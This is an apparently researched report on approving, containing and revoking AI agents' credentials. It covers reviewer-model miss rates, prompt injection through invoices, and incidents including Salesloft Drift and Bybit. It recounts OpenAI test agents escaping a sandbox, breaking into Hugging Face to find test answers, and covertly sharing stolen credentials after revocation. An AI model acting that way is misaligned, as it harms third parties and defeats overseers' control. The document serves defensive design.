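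Manual review also takes a lot of time. The median response time for a plain prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, reviewing 25,000 prompts a year would take 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks, and stop about three dangerous actions. If the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, it would interrupt the agent about 100 times a year, or roughly twice a week. Most of those interruptions would require only a retry.

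If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the person would approve about two dangerous requests a year and the check would miss one about every four years. Whatever the assumed rate, the person would let through nearly eight times as many as the check, provided both detection rates hold outside the experiment. The check missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's March test. At that rate, it would miss about four of the 25.

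The calculation also treats dangerous requests as occasional accidents, but an attacker who controls the agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 30%. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user instead of relying on the automated check. This is a reasonable precaution if the user takes it as a warning, but a user who kept approving at the measured rate would probably let the fourth attempt through.

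### Alternatives to asking every time

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that in April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. They argue that people must take part in these decisions, but that every current way of involving them either demands too much attention or gives too little protection.

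The simplest change is to ask for approval less often. If the finance manager saw only the few largest payments each day and any changes to suppliers' bank details, she might actually read the requests. But somebody has to choose what goes through without review, and more tends to be let through over time. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

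People seem to pay more attention when they approve a plan. The finance manager could approve a list of twelve payments each morning, with names and amounts. However, the agent might read an invoice containing hidden instructions after she has approved the list. Her approval protects the firm only if something restricts the agent to the plan, such as a token that permits just those twelve payments.

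Automated review avoids user fatigue, but it replaces the user's judgement with another model's. Wang and colleagues object that an attack that fools the agent may also fool its reviewer, and that no model has access to a preference the user never expressed. They also note that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That last point is already dated, because auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

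Anthropic's design partly answers the objection about shared weaknesses. The reviewing model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Instructions hidden in an invoice therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and neither can the agent's arguments for approval. But this also means the reviewer may lack information about where a detail came from. If the finance manager asks the agent to pay an invoice, such a reviewer couldn't determine whether the account number came from the firm's supplier list or from a forged bill.

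In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate comes from few cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised people to review such changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review changes rarely enough to stay careful.

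Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, write attacks designed to get past the check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic revised it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode with instructions hidden in what they read, and none succeeded. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks, so the test mostly measured how well the models resist such attacks by themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a reviewer can add, because more attacks succeeded without one. OpenAI's own automated review cut the success rate from 19% to about 6%.

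Software other than a language model can also review an agent's actions. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' linked screen traces where each piece of data came from and compares the result with the user's restrictions. When it could block actions without asking anyone, one test agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. The software needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked any action it couldn't judge, and the share of harmless runs completed fell to 77%.

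Sandboxing limits what the agent can reach, so it still protects people who have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Approval prompts reduce the likelihood, while a sandbox reduces the damage. The objection is that agents repeatedly need access to things outside the sandbox to do useful work. Sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed contributed to 41 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. Repeated offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox also led some users to turn the sandbox off.

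Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, while MCP servers run outside it. The sandbox therefore wouldn't limit how an MCP server uses a key to the accounting system. For an agent that works mostly through other companies' services, the scope of its tokens limits the damage it can do more than any boundary on its own machine.

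Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' mistakes reversible instead of asking the user to approve each action in advance. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files, because rolling back changes to files doesn't help once an agent has read an API key. If the agent has already sent that key elsewhere, the owner has to revoke it.

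## Incidents in which credentials had to be revoked

An owner revoking a stolen key may not know what else the thief took or which programs will stop working without it. Companies had to work this out under pressure after the Salesloft Drift breach in 2025, and again after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In November 2026, Microsoft described attackers' agents looking for leaked application secrets, which the owners could at least revoke. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was worse off because its own staff had approved the transaction that emptied its account.

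### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Drift exchanged data with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each company approved the connection once, and Salesforce then issued OAuth tokens to Drift.

Salesforce could revoke the tokens, and customers could withdraw their own approval, but Salesloft stored the tokens in Drift's Amazon cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that most customers probably saw Drift as another approved Salesforce app, although their data was only as safe as Salesloft's systems.

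An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the breach, dates the theft of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18.

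Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. If Salesloft decided to revoke them as soon as it confirmed the breach, revocation took about a day. By then the attackers had been exporting data for at least ten days. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have locked them out, because they had the refresh tokens too.

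The first revocation also missed some of Drift's access. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace 19 days after that first known use. It told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. A company that had linked Drift to both Salesforce and its mailbox, and had relied on the earlier announcement, might have left the mailbox open eight days longer than necessary.

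A copied bearer token is identical to the original, so nobody could revoke only the thieves' copies. Every customer therefore lost Drift's connection to Salesforce, including those whose records the thieves had never opened. Salesforce later disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products as well. Salesloft took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials, according to The Record. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* explains that Salesloft restored its own platform's connection after Mandiant, Google's incident response business, verified that the platform's systems were separate from Drift's. For many customers, the interruption probably meant that sales staff had to copy details by hand for a while, which made it an easier decision than switching off an agent that pays suppliers would have been.

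The stolen records led to a second round of revocations. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, and saw them searching the data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customer records can contain such secrets if, for example, somebody pastes a password into a support request. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable these secrets, so each organization had to search its own records, work out which secrets were still active, and revoke them in every service that accepted them.

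Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. If each had found three working secrets, they would have had more than 2,100 additional revocations to make, and no single company could have made them all at once, as Salesforce did with the earlier ones. The thieves had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so organizations could still look up what the thieves had read.

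CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, how the intruder moved from there into Drift's cloud environment, or why the company stored the tokens in that environment. SpecterOps reasons that Salesloft kept its software deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could also get into the cloud account. If so, a few carelessly stored credentials exposed the tokens of hundreds of companies.

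The thieves used Drift's tokens without going through Drift, so they did not need to mislead the chat agent. A customer could have reviewed every message Drift sent and still lost its records.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it found an intruder in its internal systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking abilities. The agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face using software flaws and stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to their test.

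Hugging Face had not given these agents any access, so to cut them off, it had to identify every credential they had collected. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes these as credentials for its cloud accounts and clusters (groups of machines that run its services), along with several that the services used.

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). By the time Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, the company had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, rebuilt the compromised machines, and started replacing other secrets as a precaution. The revoked credentials therefore worked for at most a week after the attack began, and perhaps much less.

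The agents spread through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Website owners also responded more slowly at weekends after Heartbleed, whereas software agents keep running.

Hugging Face had to search a log of more than 17,000 actions to find which credentials to revoke. It used language models to reconstruct the attack and list the credentials the agents had touched, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company. Sending the log to an outside provider would have created another copy of each credential before it was revoked.

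*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On July 4, the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal servers and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials the agents had compromised, deleted messages they had left for one another, and fixed the flaw they had used. Four days later, the agents had a new way to exchange messages, which they went on to use to share credentials. Revocation removed the access they had in early July but not their ability to find more, and many agents could soon be using a credential that one of them had found.

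OpenAI traced the break-in on its own systems on July 19 and started another round of revocations. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that it had found during the investigation but couldn't revoke itself. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that its agents were behind the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. Hugging Face had been able to revoke the credentials without knowing who had them. If it had needed to identify the thief first, revocation would have taken until at least July 20.

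In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That may be accurate, but according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI traced the activity three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

The agents had also used credentials that other people had left publicly exposed. A week later, OpenAI reported that these credentials had given the agents access to four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. OpenAI could not revoke these credentials, so it was notifying the services.

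The response created work even for people the attack may not have affected. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and those who did had to update every program that used an old token. OpenAI tightened controls on its own infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and shut down the unreleased model involved. At the time of its disclosure, Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data.

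### Leaked application secrets

The agents at OpenAI used exposed credentials while pursuing a test score. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers who deliberately set agents to look for such credentials. The attackers used a framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Their agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the affected organizations.

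An application secret is the credential that a program, such as the invoice firm's nightly reconciliation agent, presents to the issuer. Anyone who copies the secret can take authenticated actions in the application's tenant, an organization's own area of Microsoft's cloud.

If an administrator has allowed the program to read every employee's mail, the thief can read it too. The thief needs no employee's password or hardware key, because the program logs in as itself. For the same reason, the firm can't end the access by resetting the finance manager's password or disabling her account.

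If a thief steals an application's secret, the owner can delete the secret at the issuer so that the thief can't use it to get new tokens. Tokens the thief already has may keep working until they expire, and Microsoft's normally last 60 to 90 minutes. The owner can also disable the whole application, which blocks new tokens even if the thief has found a second secret but also stops the legitimate program.

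An application can have more than one secret at a time, so its owner can add a new secret, switch the program to it and then delete the leaked one without interruption. But the leaked secret works until it is deleted. If a thief is already using it, the owner may do better to delete it immediately and accept the interruption. The owner also has to check for extra secrets, because an intruder with enough access might have added one.

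Software companies often build one application for many customers, each of which approves it in its own tenant. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to target such downstream tenants. The software company can protect all its customers by deleting the leaked secret. A customer can't delete the secret, but it can withdraw its own approval without waiting for the software company. To do that, the customer first has to learn of the leak, which the software company may not know about either.

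Owners who leave a leaked key active risk someone using it. More than half of the leaked keys in the scans described earlier still worked at the last check, so many owners seem to be taking this risk, knowingly or not. The risk is greater when attackers search with agents, because agents can try, with little effort, secrets that a person might not have bothered with.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the funds in a multisignature account. The thieves didn't steal any of the account's keys; three people, including the chief executive, approved the transaction with their own hardware devices.

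The thieves had altered a web page belonging to Safe, the company whose software Bybit's signers used. The page showed a routine transfer from Bybit's long-term storage to its wallet for daily withdrawals. The signers' devices received a different instruction, which replaced the code that controlled the account. Once that instruction had three genuine signatures, the thieves controlled the account and could empty it.

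Any of the three signers could have stopped the theft by refusing to sign, as the account's design intended. But all three relied on the same false page, and the devices' small screens showed technical data that was hard to interpret. If each signer independently missed one bad transaction in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand, but a second and third signer add little protection when they all read the same false page. A finance manager runs the same risk if she relies on the agent's own software to show her what she is signing.

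Bybit couldn't undo the transaction by removing the signers' keys, because the account's new code no longer checked them. Most of the loss was in ether, and no bank or issuer could reverse that transfer. The thieves also took tokens issued by a company, which recovered about $43 million worth, or 3% of the total, because withdrawals were subject to a waiting period. Bybit kept customer withdrawals open and covered the loss with loans and purchases.

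Safe's investigation found that the attackers had compromised a developer's computer and used his active session tokens to enter Safe's cloud account, so they didn't need his second login factor. They had access for about two weeks before the theft. If Safe had noticed and revoked those tokens, the page might have stayed genuine, but Bybit couldn't revoke them and probably had no way to know about them.

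### Detection took longer than revocation

| Incident | Who could cancel the credential | From first known misuse to revocation | What revocation couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's access to Salesforce | Salesforce, Salesloft or the customer | 12 days | Exported records and the secrets in them |
| Drift's access to email | Google or the customer | 19 days | Mail the thieves had read |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 7 days at most | Internal datasets the agents had opened |
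| Leaked application secrets | The application's owner | Differs by victim | Actions already taken |
| Bybit | Nobody, once the transaction was final | Not applicable | Nearly the whole loss |

Faster detection would have helped Drift's customers more than faster revocation. Even if Salesforce had cancelled the tokens within a minute of Salesloft's confirmation, the thieves would still have had 11 days to use them. A customer could have withdrawn Drift's access at any point in that time, but had no reason to. Faster detection would also have helped more at Hugging Face, which seems to have acted quickly once it understood what was happening.

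Salesloft held the tokens of hundreds of companies in one place, so one intruder could take them all. This is the weakness that critics see in credential brokers. But Salesforce had issued the tokens, so it could cancel them all within a day. Customers revoking tokens one by one would surely have taken longer, judging by how long owners leave leaked keys active.

Revoking credentials widely made sense in both the Drift and Hugging Face cases, because the companies didn't yet know how far the intruders had got. Google's later discovery about Drift Email shows the risk of revoking too few at first. But a broad revocation interrupts people who were never at risk, and none of the companies has published how many programs stopped or how long customers took to reconnect them. Without those figures, it is hard to judge whether another company would be right to hesitate before revoking widely.

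### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases shows how often an agent's credentials get stolen. Calculating a rate from the more than 700 affected organizations would require knowing how many organizations had similar connections and how long each had been running without trouble. Companies are also more likely to publish an account when there are many victims or the sum is very large. If the finance manager notices the invoice agent behaving oddly and revokes its token within a minute, nobody writes a report. Published incidents therefore make revocation look slower than it usually is.

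Unnoticed thefts bias the record the other way. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in older versions of Azure API Management, a service that passes requests to companies' software and can store the secrets needed to do so. The flaw had let outsiders read those secrets. TobyG (2026), in *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have*, warns that most customers' logs can't show whether anyone did, because the attackers' most likely route leaves no entries. *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List*, by KBY Technologies, explains that the fix did not cancel secrets already copied. A customer has to replace all of its stored secrets or accept that a stranger may have them, and either way it may never learn whether they were stolen.

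It can be hard to determine which custody model would have prevented an incident. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only with a signature from a hardware key, copies on the thieves' machines would have been useless. But the thieves had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have requested signatures there. Salesloft hadn't published the details needed to establish whether they could have.

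At Hugging Face, the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison. Credentials that lasted an hour would have expired many times in that period, but an intruder who controls a machine can usually take the replacements. Similarly, an independent screen would probably have exposed the false transaction at Bybit, but thieves with a $1.5 billion target would presumably have looked for another way in.

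The Drift breach could provide better evidence than a single incident usually does, because one group of thieves had tokens for hundreds of companies at the same time. Those companies had presumably given Drift different amounts of access and kept different secrets in their records. Comparing what each one lost, and how long each took to replace its exposed secrets, would come close to a natural experiment on scopes and key storage. The comparison would require Salesforce and its customers to share details that most of them have good commercial reasons to keep private.

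## Practices that keep people able to revoke agents

How quickly a company can revoke credentials during a breach depends on earlier preparation, such as giving each program its own credential and recording where the credentials are. Government agencies and standards groups published a good deal of advice on such preparation for AI agents in 2026, most of it voluntary or still in draft.

### Guidance from NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

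In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also asked whether details of an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Their project covers agents that companies run themselves and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a NIST talk, counts over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned in November. NIST intends to publish a practice guide at the end, but firms don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy.

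In its August blog post, which is not binding, NIST advised giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it. It recommended short-lived, narrow tokens instead of permanent keys. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens, which appear to be the final version of the draft that recommends limiting access tokens to one hour.

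In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

In an IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues propose that every agent have exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials, and that logs record each revocation and its cause. The draft builds on finished standards such as OAuth, but the IETF tells people to cite drafts only as work in progress. The OpenID Foundation's response to NIST gives the opinion of a subgroup of its members, who want companies to be able to revoke an agent in real time without affecting its owner's account or other agents. Neither group discusses who should have the power to revoke agents.

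### A separate identity for each agent

Giving each agent its own identity lets a firm stop its invoice agent without stopping its purchasing agent, and see in its logs which one made a payment. It also helps the firm notice stolen credentials. The OpenID Foundation points out that alerts for unusual behaviour assume one actor per credential, so when an agent shares a manager's login, theft of that login is harder to detect.

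It isn't always obvious what counts as one agent. If a firm runs ten copies of an invoice agent, a shared identity lets it stop all ten at once, while separate identities let it stop a copy that has misread its instructions and leave the others running. The firm can do both if the agent has one stable name and each copy has its own short-lived credential under that name. Whether an agent should keep its identity after an update is still unresolved, according to the OpenID Foundation.

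The argument for separate identities is convincing because a service can't refuse one of two identical keys and accept the other. But neither NIST's post nor the OpenID Foundation's response measures whether firms that adopt separate identities revoke agents any sooner.

### A register with a named owner

Leaked keys often stay active because nobody knows who owns them or which programs need them. A register can record this before anything goes wrong. For each agent, it should list an owner and a deputy, every credential with the service that can cancel it, and the work that stops if the agent is shut down.

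SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), a report on an identity company's conference, lists assigning a human owner to each agent among the industry's next steps. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, the US National Security Agency advises developers to keep a trusted registry and reject any agent not listed in it.

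The credential broker should give tokens only to agents on the register, because a list that people fill in afterwards soon goes out of date. Developers then have to register an agent to get it working. The register will still miss a key that someone created directly in the accounting system, so the owner should compare the register with each service's own list of keys every month or so.

The OpenID Foundation wants firms to be able to revoke an agent immediately when its owner leaves. If this happened automatically, an agent that handles invoices would stop on the day the finance manager who owned it resigned, and people might name a shared mailbox as the owner to avoid such interruptions. It seems better to transfer the agent to the owner's deputy for two weeks and end its access if no new owner accepts it. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing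 accounts across systems, for passing these changes on to other services.

Field data on leaked keys suggest that revocation takes longer when a key has no known owner, but they don't show that a register solves the problem. A firm can test its own register with little effort by picking 20 agents at random and timing how long staff take to find each one's owner and credentials.

### Expiry by default

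The approval that lets a broker renew an agent's tokens should have an expiry date. Otherwise, an abandoned agent keeps its access for as long as the broker renews its short-lived tokens. An agent that does one afternoon's work should lose its approval that evening. NIST notes that many companies run agents for only a short time without realizing that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

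For permanent agents, the firm has to choose how often owners must renew their approval. With 40 agents and 90-day approvals, owners would together receive about three renewal requests a week, and an agent abandoned at a random moment would keep its access for 45 days on average. With 30-day approvals, the average falls to 15 days, but the requests rise to about nine a week, and owners may start approving them by reflex. Each request should show when the agent last used each permission, so that the owner can remove any it no longer needs.

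Expiry is the best supported of these practices because it ends access even if no one notices a problem, provided the service checks the date. The main drawback is that a useful agent stops working if its owner misses a renewal, so the deputy should get the reminders too.

### A switch the agent can't alter

Suppose the firm has another agent that keeps its software running. The finance manager stops the invoice agent, and the maintenance agent detects the stopped program and restarts it. This undoes her decision within seconds, even though neither agent is trying to escape control.

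The switch therefore belongs in the broker or at the issuer, under an account that no agent can use. Telling the agent in its prompt to stop when asked isn't enough, because the model may not follow the instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building ways to block or terminate agents rapidly, and designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. The firm should check that the invoice agent can't change the broker's rules, create credentials, approve its own requests, delete logs or read the mailbox that receives password resets for the broker.

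Khan's tests of SoundGate support putting the control outside the agent's own software, but the models in those tests weren't trying to get around the gate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept finding credentials after the company had revoked the ones it knew about, so how well a switch works also depends on how many other credentials the agent can reach.

### Rehearsed revocation

People may believe that they can stop an agent in seconds when nobody on duty knows the broker's password. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. For the invoice agent, a drill could work like this:

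1. Someone who doesn't normally look after the agent receives a message that it must stop, and starts a timer.
2. That person uses the register to find the agent's credentials and revokes them.
3. A test program sends harmless requests with the old tokens to each service every few seconds and records the last one that each service accepts.
4. Staff look for queued work and for credentials missing from the register.
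5. They restore the agent and write down what else stopped working.

The firm should record the human delay and the technical delay separately. If staff take 12 minutes to find the right page and the last token works for another five, cutting token lifetimes to one minute would save only four of the 17 minutes, and an up-to-date phone list might save more.

Leon's trials with deleted Google API keys show why measuring the technical delay is useful, but they aren't evidence that practice makes staff faster, although it very likely does.

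Revocation drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. If ten drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. A firm that holds four drills a year would need almost 15 years to do that, and would surely have replaced the system by then.

### A fallback for essential work

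People may leave a suspect agent running because they fear an outage. The wholesale firm can reduce that fear by having the ledger export a daily list of bills that are almost due, which staff can pay on the bank's website. At five minutes each, entering all 100 of a day's invoices by hand would take more than eight hours. If only ten are urgent, entering those takes 50 minutes a day, which the finance department can manage for a week.

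The fallback shouldn't be a spare permanent key for the agent, because people would use it in the first outage and probably forget to revoke it.

The OpenID Foundation cites Secure Boot, which checks that a computer's startup software is genuine, as an encouraging example. Its operators introduce revocations in stages to avoid outages. This shows that revocation can work across a very large number of machines. But a staged rollout takes time, so it suits planned replacements better than stopping an agent that is paying the wrong people. Surveys support the idea that fear of outages delays revocation, but they don't test whether a fallback makes people act sooner.

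### Who may revoke

If only the finance manager can stop the agent, it keeps running while she is on a plane. If three people have to agree, the firm is safer from one person's mistake but may wait an hour for the third person to answer. Suppose each of three people can respond within five minutes 60% of the time and would stop the agent by mistake once every two years. If these events are independent, the choices compare as follows.

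| Who can stop the agent | Chance of stopping it within five minutes | Mistaken stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager alone | 60% | 0.5 |
| Any one of the three | 94% | 1.5 |
| Any two together | 65% | Almost none |
| All three together | 22% | Almost none |

Letting any one of them stop the invoice agent is the best choice. If each mistaken stop lasts two hours, the firm loses about three hours of the agent's work a year, while an agent that makes wrong payments for an extra hour could cost the firm far more. The best choice might differ for an agent that controls a hospital's heating, since stopping it could be dangerous.

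Mistaken revocations do little harm only if people can undo them. A firm should therefore be able to pause an agent as well as revoke it permanently. A pause blocks new tokens but keeps the agent's approvals and settings. One person can pause the agent, but two must agree to restart it.

A switch that is easy to use also lets an angry employee, or a thief with one employee's account, halt payments at the end of the month. The firm can limit this by alerting the other two people whenever someone uses the switch, and by letting those two jointly restart the agent and suspend that person's right to stop it. Stopping every agent in the firm at once does more damage, so the firm could require two people to approve it.

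An automatic monitor could respond faster than any of the three, but it makes mistakes too. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular situations and automating the enforcement. If a monitor wrongly flags one call in 1,000 and each flag stops the agent, an agent that makes 300 calls a day would stop about every three days. The monitor should therefore normally block only the suspicious call, and pause the agent after several suspicious calls.

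### Emergency access and the revoker's own key

The people who can stop the agent need another way to log in when their usual login fails. If the identity provider goes down while the agent is paying the wrong supplier, nobody can reach a stop button behind that provider's login page. The firm can keep an emergency account at the broker that works without the provider, and store the account's hardware key in a sealed envelope in the office safe.

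Emergency accounts often have full administrative rights, which makes them worth stealing. An emergency account for stopping agents needs only the right to pause them, so a thief who took its key could halt the firm's work but couldn't read the firm's mail or move its money. Staff should use the key in every drill, because a key that nobody has tried for two years may belong to a deleted account.

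The same key helps if the finance manager loses her own. Without that key or a deputy with a separate login, the agent would keep running until she recovered her account. An attacker might also impersonate her and claim to have lost her key, so a second person should confirm any replacement face to face.

For a more dangerous agent, the firm could require someone to confirm each morning that it may continue. If everyone lost their keys, the agent would stop on its own the next day. However, this adds about 250 prompts a year and stops the agent whenever people forget.

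### The invoice agent's full design

The wholesale firm can combine these practices in one design. Its figures are assumptions, and another firm might reasonably choose others.

The invoice agent has its own identity and a private key in its server's security chip. The finance manager owns the agent, and the purchasing manager is her deputy. A broker on a separate machine holds the long-lived credentials for the mailbox, ledger and bank. Either manager can pause the agent at the broker.

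The broker gives the agent a 15-minute token that can only read the accounts mailbox. For the ledger, it gives a five-minute token that can create invoices for existing suppliers but can't delete anything or change bank details. Staff change bank details themselves, after phoning the supplier.

The agent can also queue payments of up to €5,000 each to existing suppliers, with a daily limit of €50,000. The broker checks each payment against these limits and issues a token that lasts two minutes and permits only that payment. The bank holds the day's payments until 4 p.m. so that staff can cancel them. Suppliers usually allow weeks for payment, so the delay causes almost no problems.

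For payments above €5,000, one of the managers must check the payee, account number and amount in the bank's app and sign with a passkey that stays on her phone. For payments above €50,000, two of three people (the managers and a director) must sign. They use a threshold signature if the bank accepts one, and the bank's two-person approval otherwise.

| Access | Lifetime | Prompts per day | Revocation delay | Effect of an issuer outage | Recovery from loss |
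|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | 15 minutes | 0 | Up to 15 minutes | Reading stops within 15 minutes and mail waits | The broker gets a new token |
| Filing invoices | 5 minutes | 0 | Up to 5 minutes | Filing stops within 5 minutes and invoices wait | The broker gets a new token |
| Payments up to €5,000 | 2 minutes, for one payment | 0 | Up to 2 minutes, but staff must cancel queued payments | The agent can't queue payments, so staff pay urgent bills | The broker gets a new token |
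| Payments above €5,000 | One signature for one payment | 5 | None for unsigned payments, but staff must cancel queued ones | Staff pay urgent bills if the bank's app still works | The other manager signs |

The design needs some cooperation from the other companies. If the accounting company offers only a broad scope, or the bank can't restrict a token to one payment, the broker has to send the requests itself and enforce the limits. If the bank can't hold payments until the afternoon, the broker can hold them instead.

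### Four tests of the design

A thief who copies the ledger token at a random moment can use it for two and a half minutes on average. At ten requests a second, the thief could file 1,500 false invoices in that time, which staff would have to find and delete. The false invoices could cause payments only to existing suppliers and only up to the daily limit, so the firm would have a good chance of getting the money back. If the accounting company requires proof of possession, the copied token is useless without the key in the server's chip.

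A thief who controls the server can keep asking the broker for new tokens until the finance manager pauses the agent. The last token then expires within 15 minutes, but any mail the thief has read by then stays exposed. The other agents keep working, and the broker's long-lived credentials don't need replacing unless the thief also got into the broker.

If the finance manager loses her phone, whoever finds it still needs her PIN or fingerprint to sign a payment. The purchasing manager asks the bank to remove the phone and approves the large payments until she has a new one. The agent keeps filing invoices, and the purchasing manager can still pause it. Payments above €50,000 need both his and the director's signatures. The design would fail this test if both managers were away and the firm had a €20,000 bill due that day, so the director should be able to stand in for either of them.

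Suppose next that the mail company's token issuer goes down for two hours. The agent stops reading mail within 15 minutes, but it can still file the invoices it has already read and queue their payments, because the ledger and the bank have their own issuers. At a hundred invoices in an eight-hour day, up to 25 would be waiting when the issuer comes back. An outage at the broker is more disruptive because it stops all the agent's work within 15 minutes. It also makes the pause button unavailable, but the agent can't keep acting for long without new tokens.

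The hardest test is stopping the agent during a payment. At ten o'clock, a finance manager notices that the agent is paying some invoices twice. It has queued 30 payments and is sending the 31st. She pauses it, but it already has a token for the 31st payment, which may still reach the bank. She waits two minutes for the token to expire, then checks whether the bank's list shows 30 payments or 31. She has until four o'clock to cancel the duplicates.

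If each payment has its own reference number and the bank rejects repeats, restarting the agent won't send the 31st payment twice. If she notices the problem at five o'clock, the money is already gone and she has to ask the suppliers to return it. The bank's list and the afternoon deadline therefore protect her more in this case than the two-minute token does.

### Making the secure path the easy one

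A developer who can paste a permanent key in two minutes is unlikely to wait two weeks for access to the broker. NIST argues that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" for consumers, or they will keep sharing their credentials with agents. Inside companies, according to the OpenID Foundation, identity teams report having days rather than months to connect an agent and fall back on existing API keys. The foundation warns that too much friction drives people to insecure workarounds. A reader from the security company Atsign commented under NIST's post that each of these bad habits began as the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon".

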